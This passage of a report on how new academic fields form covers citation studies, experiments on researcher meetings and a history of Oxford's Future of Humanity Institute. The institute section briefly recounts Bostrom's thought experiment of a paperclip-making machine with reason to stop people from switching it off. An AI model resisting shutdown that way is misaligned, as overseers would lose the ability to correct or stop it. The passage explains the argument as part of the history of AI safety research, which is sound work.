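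A better test would be to remove everyone who has worked at the institute from the network and see whether the rest stay connected. Suppose that 300 people have published on rising groundwater, 240 of them belong to the giant component, and 15 have ever held a post at the founding institute. If 200 of the others remain connected after those 15 are removed, research groups elsewhere must be working with each other directly. If the network splits into thirty pieces, those pieces were connected only through the institute. Neither Bettencourt and Kaiser nor Citron and Way tried this, although many databases record authors' employers, which would make it fairly easy.

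Even a network that passed would not show whether the research was any good. Parapsychology suggests that people can work together as readily on a mistaken idea as on a correct one. The cold fusion result doesn't establish that networks detect error, because it is only one case, and cold fusion researchers may have stayed in small groups because so few outsiders would risk their reputations by joining them.

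Co-authorship is also a better measure for laboratory sciences than for subjects in which people write alone. Many early bioethicists were philosophers, theologians and lawyers, who often publish alone. In a co-authorship network, Beauchamp and Childress would appear as one link, and Callahan's solo essays would add none. The network would also leave out thousands of hospital committees, whose members use bioethics without publishing anything. An analyst who had only the publication record might conclude that complexity science had done better than bioethics, although the jobs and users in each field suggest the opposite.

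### What complexity researchers cite

Unlike co-authorship, references can show whether people who never meet rely on the same ideas. Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, used them to look for the general theory that Santa Fe's founders had wanted. If such a theory existed, physicists, biologists and sociologists should all cite its main books and papers.

They collected about 215,000 papers and measured the similarity of each pair by the references the two had in common:

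similarity = shared references / √(references in the first paper × references in the second)

For example, if one paper has 25 references, another has 36 and they share 6, the similarity is 6/√(25 × 36), or 0.2. A program then divided the 141,000 papers published from 2000 to 2008 into groups with similar references. Grauwin and colleagues looked for the works that did most to connect different groups.

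*Numerical Recipes*, a manual of computing routines, connected the most groups. It did about twice as much connecting as Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, which came second. A 1953 paper on simulation by Metropolis and others came third, published three decades before Metropolis helped to found the Santa Fe Institute. Kauffman's 1993 book on self-organisation, in which large patterns arise from local interactions, came fifth. The researchers shared a set of tools and a loose idea, but no theory.

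Works that did claim universal principles had a narrower audience, with more than 90% of their citations coming from other modellers. Experimenters rarely cited the models, although modellers often cited experiments to justify them. A survey of complex networks by Réka Albert and Albert-László Barabási was the most cited work of the period in this collection, but it connected little besides network research and Bak's self-organised criticality.

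When disciplines exchanged ideas, they did so through small specialist groups. Grauwin and colleagues call these "trading zones", a term from the historian Peter Galison, who compared them to ports where merchants with no common language invent a simple one. In the 2000s, biologists needed help with data from new chips that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once, and computer scientists had methods for sorting data into groups. Papers on analysing gene chips made up 2.3% of the research on neural networks but accounted for 46% of its links with biology. Biologists cited the results, so they were evidently using them.

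Computational systems biology, which simulates the workings of cells, accounted for about half of the citation links between biology and the study of dynamical systems. But its researchers mostly cited biologists who did not cite them back. The other trading zone between the two fields had about as many links, but the direction of the citations shows that biologists had adopted only that one.

Grauwin and colleagues use the history of self-organisation to answer a possible defence of the general theory, that such links take time to form and the data stop in 2008. In the 1980s, many scientists hoped self-organisation would explain nearly everything in nature. It led to active research on cell skeletons, crystal growth and other topics, but by the 2000s each of these groups was closer to its own discipline than to the others. No work was among the ten most used references in every group.

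The study uses a different kind of evidence but supports what Li Vigni later heard in interviews. Several of its authors worked at complex systems institutes in Lyon and Paris, so they had little reason to want this result.

### The dispute over cognitive science

Cognitive science, the study of the mind as a processor of information, had no single founding institute. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation described it as the shared project of psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. By then the field had a journal, and a society followed in 1979.

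Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) argue in *What happened to cognitive science?* that cognitive science failed to become a coherent interdisciplinary field. They used two indicators from publications, the departments of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* and the pattern of citations between journals. They took two more from universities, the subjects of cognitive science faculty's doctorates and the content of undergraduate degrees in North America. All four indicators supported their argument. Psychology had largely absorbed the research, and universities did not agree on what cognitive science students should learn.

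A journal of the Cognitive Science Society published replies from critics, few of whom disputed that psychology was dominant. Gentner had herself complained of this in 2010. Her 2019 paper, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, cites Richard Cooper's figures on papers submitted to the society's main journal. Authors could name more than one discipline for each paper.

| Discipline named by authors | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
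|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| Artificial intelligence and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

Psychology's share had started to fall, but computer scientists were leaving faster. Gentner partly blames reviewers who insisted that every paper include an experiment on people, which shut out researchers who built models. Many AI researchers had also moved to companies where they didn't need to think about the mind. In *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, Abburu and Mukherjee later examined keywords and departments from leading journals between 2012 and 2022 and concluded that the field was still largely psychology.

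The main disagreement is over whether this counts as failure. Núñez and colleagues hold that the founders wanted an integrated science. Gentner asked two of the founders, Donald Norman and Allan Collins, and both denied it. Norman added that physics and biology have no single coherent view either. Their testimony is some evidence, but they were recalling their intentions after forty years, and Gentner had sent them the critical article with her question. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, also reject the criteria and say the field is thriving. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* concedes that the field has not followed the path its founders expected.

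Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticizes the method Núñez and colleagues used in their citation analysis, which sorts journals into a tree and places each on a single branch. A journal that draws on six disciplines belongs on several branches, but the method allows only one. Since most of the journal's authors trained as psychologists and cite what they know, the method tends to group it with psychology. Schunn also points out that, in the same diagrams, the main cognitive science journals moved closer to each other and further from the traditional cognitive psychology journals between 2000 and 2014.

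This objection is good, but it affects only one of the four indicators. The disagreement over degrees is more worrying, because Laitko thought standardised training distinguished disciplines from passing groups. An employer who hires a graduate in cognitive science can't be sure whether she has studied neuroscience or linguistics. Schunn replies that psychology might fail this test too, and that departments specialise because they compete for students and money. If every department relied on neuroscience, a cut in its funding would hurt them all.

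Cognitive science is a field by this report's definition, though a lopsided one. It has departments, degrees, a society and journals, and no founder or institute controls them. It has also survived serious disagreement. Its original researchers thought of the mind as manipulating symbols, and in the 1980s a rival group proposed networks of simple units instead. Each side was scathing about the other, but the society's journal and conference included work from both. A field can exist without its disciplines being integrated, and founders who want integration can't count on a society and a journal to produce it.

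### Deciding which papers belong

Each of these results depends on where the analysts drew the boundary of the field, and they drew it in very different ways.

| Study | What counted as part of the field | What this could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Papers that cite any of five early works | Leaves out anyone who ignores the founders |
| Citron and Way | Papers with similar words in their titles and abstracts | Separates people who study one thing under different names |
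| Grauwin and colleagues | Papers with any of several dozen keywords | Lets in papers that use the words in another sense |
| Núñez and colleagues | Journals, departments and degrees in cognitive science | Leaves out research on the mind that appears elsewhere |

Grauwin and colleagues chose their keywords with the help of experts, mainly from the complex systems institute in Lyon. They preferred to include too many papers rather than too few, and about 40% of the papers matched only because they contained a form of "complex" together with "control". Most of these came from biology, where "complex" often means a group of molecules bound together. They formed separate groups at the edge of the map, such as immunology, so they probably did little harm to the main result. But a simple count of papers would have made the field look much larger than it was.

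The rule that Lee and colleagues used matters more for judging a founding institute. If a paper counts as part of a field only when it cites the founders, the founders will be central in every analysis, and the analysis will miss any rival group that has stopped citing them. Such a group would be some of the best evidence that the field no longer depends on its founders. Anyone who counts AI safety papers faces a similar choice, since many people work on the reliability of AI systems without using the phrase "AI safety".

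The contents of papers can show changes in a field that a count of researchers' departments would miss. For example, a psychologist may study something that no psychologist studied in 1978. *A Simple, interpretable method to identify surprising topic shifts in scientific fields* applies this approach to cognitive science, looking for topics that appear or vanish over time.

### What centres do for their members

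Researchers can also use publication records to track individuals' work before and after they join a centre. In *Superstars in the making?*, Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018) did this for Stanford University faculty between 1993 and 2014. They recorded whether each faculty member had no tie, a weak tie or a strong tie to an interdisciplinary centre in a given year, then examined that person's work the following year. Besides publications, they counted grants, inventions, students, prizes, media mentions and several kinds of funding.

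The centres attracted people who were already productive, who then became even more active across a broad range of these measures. The increase was larger than for departments or for older arrangements such as joint appointments, in which a professor belongs to two departments.

Some of the difference in output between members and non-members may predate the centre. Suppose, with invented figures, that a centre's members publish six papers a year and other professors publish four. If the members were already publishing five and a half before they joined, the centre accounts for at most half a paper of the two-paper difference. A director who compares members with non-members in an annual report will nearly always overstate the centre's effect.

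Looking at the following year reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A professor may join a centre just before a large project produces results, and would have published more anyway. The centre may also have invited her because it expected those results. Biancani and colleagues studied one rich university, whose president's office helped pay for the research, so the increases might be smaller at a university with less money.

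*The Semiformal Organization*, another study of Stanford, suggests how centres might have these effects. It describes them as groups that the university sponsors and professors join voluntarily, in addition to their departments. A university can't order a chemist and a lawyer to work together, but it can fund a centre where they are likely to meet.

*Prominent but Less Productive*, a study of almost 900 scientists based at research centres and 32,000 of their articles, concludes that scientists who do more interdisciplinary work are more prominent but publish less. This is compatible with the results from Stanford if centres give their members money and assistants while interdisciplinary work takes longer. A postdoctoral researcher with two years left on a contract may need papers sooner than a tenured professor, who can wait for the prominence.

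The benefits may also go mainly to people who are already well known. In *Streams of Thought*, Rawlings, McFarland and colleagues traced how references passed between 1,007 faculty members from 1997 to 2006. Collaboration across the university became denser, but star researchers led it and the flow of knowledge became more centralised around them, so the network could lose many of its connections when they retire.

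All these measures describe members of a centre, and a centre can make its members more productive without creating a field. If twelve hydrologists at the groundwater institute double their output, other universities may still have nobody who can teach the subject. To find out whether a field has formed, researchers would have to track students and visitors after they leave and check whether they continue working on groundwater with people who have never been to the institute.

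Bishop, Huck and colleagues (2014) combined the publication records of one centre's members with interviews to find out why membership changed their work. They spoke to the members whose publishing and collaboration had changed most. These members could explain what the centre gave them, but they couldn't know what they would have done without it. Estimating that requires a comparison group of people who were equally keen to take part but were left out by chance.

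## Experiments on bringing researchers together

Most research institutes assume that people from different disciplines will start to work together once they meet. Comparisons of centre members with other researchers can't show whether this is true, so several teams have studied meetings that the participants did not choose, which came about through a lottery, a scheduling program, a hurricane or the removal of asbestos.

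### Joint applications and proposals

In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as MRI. Applicants had to attend one of three identical evening events. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned the 402 attendees to rooms, with four rooms each night. Each room held about 30 to 40 people, who spent 90 minutes presenting their ideas on posters and discussing other people's. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so sharing a room gave people little advantage beyond having met.

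Boudreau and colleagues compared pairs of researchers who shared a room with pairs who came on the same night but were in different rooms. Of about 20,000 pairs in different rooms, 33 applied for a grant together, or 0.16%. Of about 6,700 pairs in the same room, 19 did, or 0.28%. That is a 75% increase, but only eight more pairs than the 11 expected at the different-room rate. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 4% to 112%, and the simplest version of the comparison is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

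A much larger effect comes from the Scialog conferences, three-day meetings run by the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American funder. Each brings together about 50 early-career scientists and 10 senior ones. A computer program assigns them to discussion groups of about ten and to small groups of three or four. At the end, participants form teams and write proposals, and the funder pays for five to eight of them.

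Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, studied 254 participants at four of these conferences. Among 984 pairs who did not know each other beforehand, 15% of those who shared a small group wrote a proposal together, compared with 1.7% of those who could have shared one but didn't.

The program's assignments were not random, because it mixed disciplines and research methods and tended to separate people who already had professional ties. For one conference, Zajdela and colleagues therefore compared the real schedule with 2,500 alternatives that the program had rated about as highly. If contact made no difference to who teamed up, future teammates should have had about as much contact under the alternatives as under the real schedule. They had more under the real schedule in over 99% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that contact caused the teams to form,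 unless the organisers picked the schedule by guessing who would get on. Three of the six authors worked for the funder.

The Scialog effect is probably so large because participants had to choose teammates quickly from a small group. At Harvard, people could apply with any colleague, and two thirds of the applications included only one person who had attended the event. An institute's visitors are more like the Harvard participants, since they can go home and keep working with the people they already know.

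Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, asked whether three people are more likely to form a team if all three have met together. Zajdela was by then affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute. Of almost 114,000 possible trios at the same four conferences, 52 wrote a proposal. In their statistical model, a trio with no contact had about one chance in 20,000 of writing one. For a trio that had spent half an hour together as a group, the chance was about one in 900. The increase was far smaller when only two of the three had spent that time together. The results are correlations, as Zajdela and Landry acknowledge, but they suggest that organisers should plan small groups as well as pairs.

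Meeting did not appear to improve the proposals at either the Harvard event or the Scialogs. Reviewers at Harvard gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had been in the same room and pairs who had been in different rooms, and contact at the Scialogs had no detectable effect on which proposals won funding.

### Papers in the following years

An application takes a few weeks' work, and many never lead to any research. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tracked the publications of 306 of the Harvard participants from 2013 to 2018. Despite the extra applications, pairs who had shared a room published no more papers together, on average, than pairs who had not. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of about two thirds, so the evening may still have had a lasting effect.

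A longer meeting had a similarly disappointing result. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention to enhance collaboration* (Hawk, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) tested "Innovation Labs", five-day residential events where researchers from many disciplines form teams and develop proposals. The team selected 95 early-career medical researchers, invited 47 at random and left the other 48 to their usual work. The labs produced 12 new teams, and 77% of the participants who gave feedback at the end agreed that their lab had met its goal of forming new collaborations.

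Hawk and colleagues then counted each person's co-authors from 3 to 21 months after the lab. The number had grown about equally in both groups, although visitors' feedback alone would have suggested that the labs were a success. People invited to the labs reported more grant applications, but only in the analysis that counted missing answers as zero, and the comparison group had more missing answers. The trial was too small to detect modest effects, and 21 months is early for a new team to publish.

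The best evidence that meetings lead to published work comes from a cancelled conference. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the programme, which was already public, to identify who would have been there. For comparison it used the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar event that went ahead that April. The data covered 17,467 academics on the two meetings' programmes from 2009 to 2012.

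They compared the change in joint work among participants in the New Orleans meeting, which the hurricane cancelled, with the change among participants in the Midwest meeting, so that a decline across the whole discipline would not count as an effect of the hurricane. They excluded pairs who were already presenting a paper together, and papers that appeared too soon to have begun at the meeting. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of writing with another participant by 16%, and the loss was entirely in work between people at different institutions.

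Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the participants should have produced 624 joint papers but produced 548, a loss of 76, or about one for every 55 people on the programme. The association's job market was also cancelled, which could account for some of the loss if new jobs lead to new co-authors. But the programme listed some co-authors who never planned to travel, which would make the effect on those who did look smaller than it was.

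Campos and colleagues also found that conferences made co-authorship networks less clustered, meaning a person's co-authors were less likely to have written with one another. This is stronger evidence that conferences connect separate groups than the coinciding dates Lee and colleagues found. Meetings can also help existing work. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the same cancellation to estimate that presenting an article raises its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

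### Meetings across disciplines

The Harvard experiment is better evidence on whether people from different disciplines will work together than a conference for political scientists, because better imaging requires people who understand the machines and people who understand the diseases. But the gain in applications came from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. The figures given by Boudreau and colleagues imply that about 0.14% of pairs from different areas applied together, whether or not they had shared a room. Pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician also showed no sign of gaining more than other pairs.

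The follow-up found a different pattern for papers. It reports that talking at the event led to about 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and about one fewer for pairs in the same area. Pairs with no overlap did not clearly benefit. Lane and colleagues suggest that people need some shared knowledge to understand each other, but may become rivals if they share too much. This is plausible, but only 1.9% of the pairs, or about 300, had partly overlapping areas, and the confidence interval for the effect on these pairs runs from a small loss to a gain of 2.6 papers.

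Years of contact may do more for such pairs than a single evening. In 1997 work began to remove asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris, and over the next 17 years its laboratories moved in five waves, often with little notice and little say in where they went. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used 39,527 publications to track 383 pairs of laboratories that ended up in the same building. He compared each pair's record before and after the move, and used other pairs to control for general changes over time.

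Sharing a building made joint research 3.5 times as likely. The increase came mostly from laboratories that had previously been less likely to come across each other's work. Catalini found no rise in collaboration before the moves, which suggests the laboratories had not arranged to be near their preferred partners. Joint research still remained rare, with only 0.4% of all pairs of laboratories publishing together in a given year.

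The contrast with Harvard may arise because two neurologists can recognise a shared interest in front of a poster, while a chemist and a physicist may need many conversations before one has a question the other can help with. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but if it is right, long stays would be better than workshops for joining distant subjects.

Laboratories also seem to have worked with new neighbours in place of other partners. During the moves, they did more of their research internally and less with other laboratories on the campus, although they worked more with those in the same building. Catalini treats these totals as descriptive, because other changes at the time could have affected them. If the moves did cause these shifts, counting only the new partnerships would overstate the benefit of moving.

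The asbestos work also separated 248 pairs of laboratories that had shared a building, with no significant effect on whether they published together. This suggests that people who know each other can keep collaborating after one of them leaves, which is encouraging for a visiting institute. But the separated laboratories stayed on the same campus, where any two laboratories were on average 170 metres apart, and a visitor who returns to another continent faces a much larger obstacle. The separated laboratories also became less similar in their topics and in the papers they cited, as one would expect of visitors who return to their home disciplines.

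### Causing a collaboration and causing a field

A founder wants to know whether people will be teaching, studying and working in a subject decades later. The experiments measured much earlier results.

| Study | Contact | Outcome | Time from contact to last measurement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | 90 minutes | Joint grant applications | About five weeks | Up 75% |
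| Lane and colleagues | The same 90 minutes | Joint papers | Almost seven years | None on average |
| Zajdela and colleagues | A small-group session at a three-day conference | Joint proposals | The end of the conference | 8.7 times as likely among strangers |
| Hawk and colleagues | Five days | Number of co-authors | 21 months | None detected |
| Campos and colleagues | A cancelled four-day conference | Joint papers | About four years | Down 16% |
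| Catalini | Years in one building | Joint papers | Up to 13 years | 3.5 times as likely |

Suppose the groundwater institute invites 60 researchers to a workshop, which makes 1,770 possible pairs. At the rates in the Harvard experiment, about three pairs would apply for a grant together without the workshop and about five with it. Some of the two additional applications would fail, and some successful teams would publish once and then stop working together. Even a lasting partnership would not by itself provide training or jobs in the subject.

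Successful collaborations therefore don't necessarily help create a field, and losing some doesn't necessarily endanger one. Political science lost dozens of papers to the hurricane but kept its departments, journals and jobs. Henry Manne's seminars helped law and economics spread whether or not attendees wrote papers together.

These studies give an institute's director reason to introduce people from different institutions, put them in small groups and, if possible, give those from distant subjects years together. They give less reason to hold a single large workshop on an interdisciplinary theme. None tested a semester-long stay like those at the Simons Institute.

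The experiments also can't show whether an institute needs permanent posts. Nearly three quarters of the Harvard participants were faculty members, and Hawk and colleagues admitted only people with faculty appointments. Most participants thus already had a paid academic career, which Ben-David and Collins thought was what a new field needs most. None of the studies compared a standalone institute with a hosted one, or tested whether protection from an established profession helps an unpopular idea survive.

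An institute with more good applicants than places could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, then follow everyone in the lottery for ten years to see whether those who became fellows were more likely to stay in the subject, find jobs in it and train students. This would measure the institute's effect on individual careers, but not on the field as a whole.

To test whether institutes help create fields, a donor would have to choose at random which subjects get one. The donor might found institutes for ten of twenty neglected subjects and, after twenty years, count how many subjects in each group had become fields. Even this expensive experiment could easily give a misleading result. If seven of the twenty subjects would have become fields anyway, chance alone would put five or more of them in the funded group about one time in six.

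## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, helped to make AI safety an academic subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project, and the university closed it in April 2024. By then other organisations had taken up its subjects, much as cultural studies had spread before the University of Birmingham closed its cultural studies centre.

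Most of the evidence comes from people who worked at the institute. In its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) looks back on eighteen years as a researcher there and warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete. The fullest outside account is *The Misfit Prodigy* by the journalist Ough (2025), who interviewed former staff and a few critics. Oxford has issued only short statements, so the philosophy faculty's side of its quarrel with the institute is mostly missing.

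### A three-year project

In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and then wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of the money paid for Bostrom's institute, which had three salaried researchers besides him in its early years. They were to study large questions about humanity's future, including which new technologies might end it. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that the institute began with none of these.

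Martin's money was not enough, so the staff also took grants for work they thought less important. Their first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve healthy people's abilities. They did the work the grant required and used the rest of the time it funded to pursue other questions. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers who rely on the same catastrophe models could all fail together. By Sandberg's figures, 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, and 20% each from Amlin and private donors. These shares total 100% without the European money, so they understate how much the institute depended on ordinary research grants.

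In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the same subject. Both brought together people who had been working separately on dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. AI was only one topic among several. One speaker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI with no academic post. Oxford's name probably helped the institute, a group of four researchers, attract both established scientists and outsiders like Yudkowsky.

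### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, those that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The chapter on AI soon outgrew the rest. Meanwhile the debate on human enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and the staff came to think that AI mattered more. In January 2011 they held their first conference on AI, where Bostrom circulated an early draft and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

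The draft became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people. Two claims Bostrom published in 2012 are central to its argument. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did.

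The book's success brought in much more money. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a newer organisation concerned with the same risks, gave researchers at the institute $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy, for which Muehlhauser wrote his case studies of new fields, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Its two grants were together about three and a half times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given by 2016.

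### Handing a topic on

Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its staff looked for a neglected topic, showed that research on it could make progress, attracted able people to it and, once the topic was established, moved on to another.

AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should control AI, went through all of these steps. In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams developing AI. If one team is two months ahead of a rival that is prepared to skip safety testing, the leader can test for only two months without losing the race, even if thorough testing takes six. The model was simple, but definite enough for other researchers to criticise and extend.

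In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined the institute to set up a programme on AI governance. A workshop that year led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, with authors from several organisations. Dafoe published a research agenda, and Jeffrey Ding wrote a study of China's AI capabilities that corrected common mistakes about the country's competition with the United States. The programme grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

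The last step was less deliberate than the greenhouse comparison suggests. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. With a more flexible host, the team might have stayed, and the institute would not have had its best example of handing on a topic.

Other topics had varied results.

| Topic | Work at the institute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Human enhancement | European project, 2006–2008 | Most staff moved on around 2010 |
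| Copying a brain into software | Workshop in 2007 and technical plan in 2008 | Still a small, specialised field; a follow-up workshop met in 2023 |
| Automation and jobs | Programme on future technology from 2011 | Another Oxford programme continued the work |
| Shared models in insurance | Project with Amlin, 2013–2016 | Another Oxford institute took over the research |
| AI governance | Programme from 2017 | Independent organisation from 2021 |

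These examples come from an insider's report, which may leave out topics that failed, but they suggest that a topic spreads beyond an institute when people elsewhere already want work on it. By 2021, governments, companies and donors wanted advice on AI, but few employers needed a specialist in brain emulation.

When an institute hands on a successful topic, it also loses some of its best people. It can recover if it can hire others for the next topic, but the Future of Humanity Institute lost its largest team the year after the faculty had stopped it from hiring.

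### Growth inside a philosophy faculty

At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. Its Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, gave young researchers two years to explore and learn. The institute also funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

All of this had to pass through the Faculty of Philosophy, which was used to appointing philosophers to long-lasting posts. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, even after the funder and the university had approved it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a project at the institute that forecast the spread of the disease. A donor offered to pay to expand the project, but this never happened because accepting the money and hiring outside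 programmers proved too difficult.

In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. The freeze did more damage than it would have done to an ordinary department because the institute depended on frequent hiring. Dismissing anyone at Oxford is very hard, so Bostrom offered contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them. This let him take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant that most of the staff would leave within three years and need replacing. By June 2022, according to Ough, the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. Much of the £13.3 million grant was never spent.

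The faculty had some reason to be annoyed. Institute staff travelled without risk assessments and used their own email accounts. They once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophers also wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted ideas that could improve the world.

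Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom says this set the institute back by about a year. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Former staff told Ough that this was badly received.

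### The dispute over the closure

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom says the university told him it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of the book chapter, includes a vaguer official statement that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on closure after doing so. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, a spokesperson praised the institute's contribution and gave no reason for closing it.

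Many outsiders suspected that a scandal was behind the closure. In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996, along with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In the email, he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says he later asked Oxford whether the email had affected the decision to close the institute and was told it had not.

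The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone the university had consulted for a review of the institute recalled that relations were already "highly dysfunctional" before the scandal. The email may still have made the institute harder to rescue. Sam Bankman-Fried, a fraudster, had planned to give heavily to causes like the institute's, and the collapse of his cryptocurrency business in 2022 may also have made a rescue harder.

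Another participant in the same discussion sympathised with Oxford, arguing that the institute had blurred the line between research and activism, for example by proposing a national institute for biological security. A third replied that social scientists recommend policies all the time, which is a good answer. The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject either, since within four months of the closure Oxford announced a new laboratory there for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff.

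Sandberg blames the faculty for a "gradual suffocation" but admits three failures by the institute. Its leaders put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because they misjudged how people would take their messages, and kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, another online discussion, quotes Sandberg comparing Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

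The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, allows a rough comparison. It belonged to the same faculty, worked on overlapping questions and later shared a building with Bostrom's institute. It published mainly in philosophy and economics journals, the kind of work the faculty already valued, and a former employee of Bostrom's institute recalled that the Global Priorities Institute could still hire during the freeze. The faculty could therefore accept an institute of this kind if it was easier to manage. But the Global Priorities Institute also closed, in July 2025, without giving a reason, so good relations with a faculty may not be enough to keep an institute open.

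### Critics of the research

The institute's circle was small and its members had much in common. Bostrom and Sandberg had belonged to the same online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human biology radically, and they lived in the same house in Oxford. Their colleague Toby Ord helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor, drew on the movement's ideas, and from 2021 the institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether the researchers, their donors and their keenest readers checked one another's work or merely agreed with it.

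Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's work was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thinks researchers should ask which actors and institutions keep producing existential risks, rather than sort the risks into separate categories such as AI and disease. The institute's staff usually replied that a small group could achieve little by tackling such deep causes. Cremer also thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting.

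The philosopher Émile Torres, who found the 1996 email, has called longtermism "eugenics on steroids". Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. Bostrom's email and the institute's early interest in enhancement made the charge easier to believe, but the charge is mostly about motives and would not show that a particular argument about AI was wrong.

### What the institute began and what it shared

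Some of the many concepts that Sandberg credits the institute with inventing are older than it is. Bostrom published his paper on existential risk in 2002 and followed it in 2003 with one on "astronomical waste", the vast loss of future lives if humanity develops too slowly or dies out. Drexler, who joined in 2011 after his own field had stalled, was already known for "exploratory engineering", which uses known physics to work out what future machines could do.

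The "unilateralist's curse" can more fairly be called the institute's own idea. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas used the term for cases in which any one of several well-meaning groups can do something that affects everybody. Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a dangerous virus, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

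AI safety had several sources. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were working on it at the same time, and Armstrong wrote a paper with them on building machines that would accept correction. Cambridge had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director. The Future of Life Institute organised influential AI conferences in 2015 and 2017. Sandberg concedes that for many topics, the Future of Humanity Institute's associates elsewhere did most of the work of building the field.

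AI companies contributed some of the most widely used methods. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at the institute, but they helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback while working for companies. In this method, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Companies had the computers and the models to test such ideas. The institute contributed by interesting some able people in the problem early.

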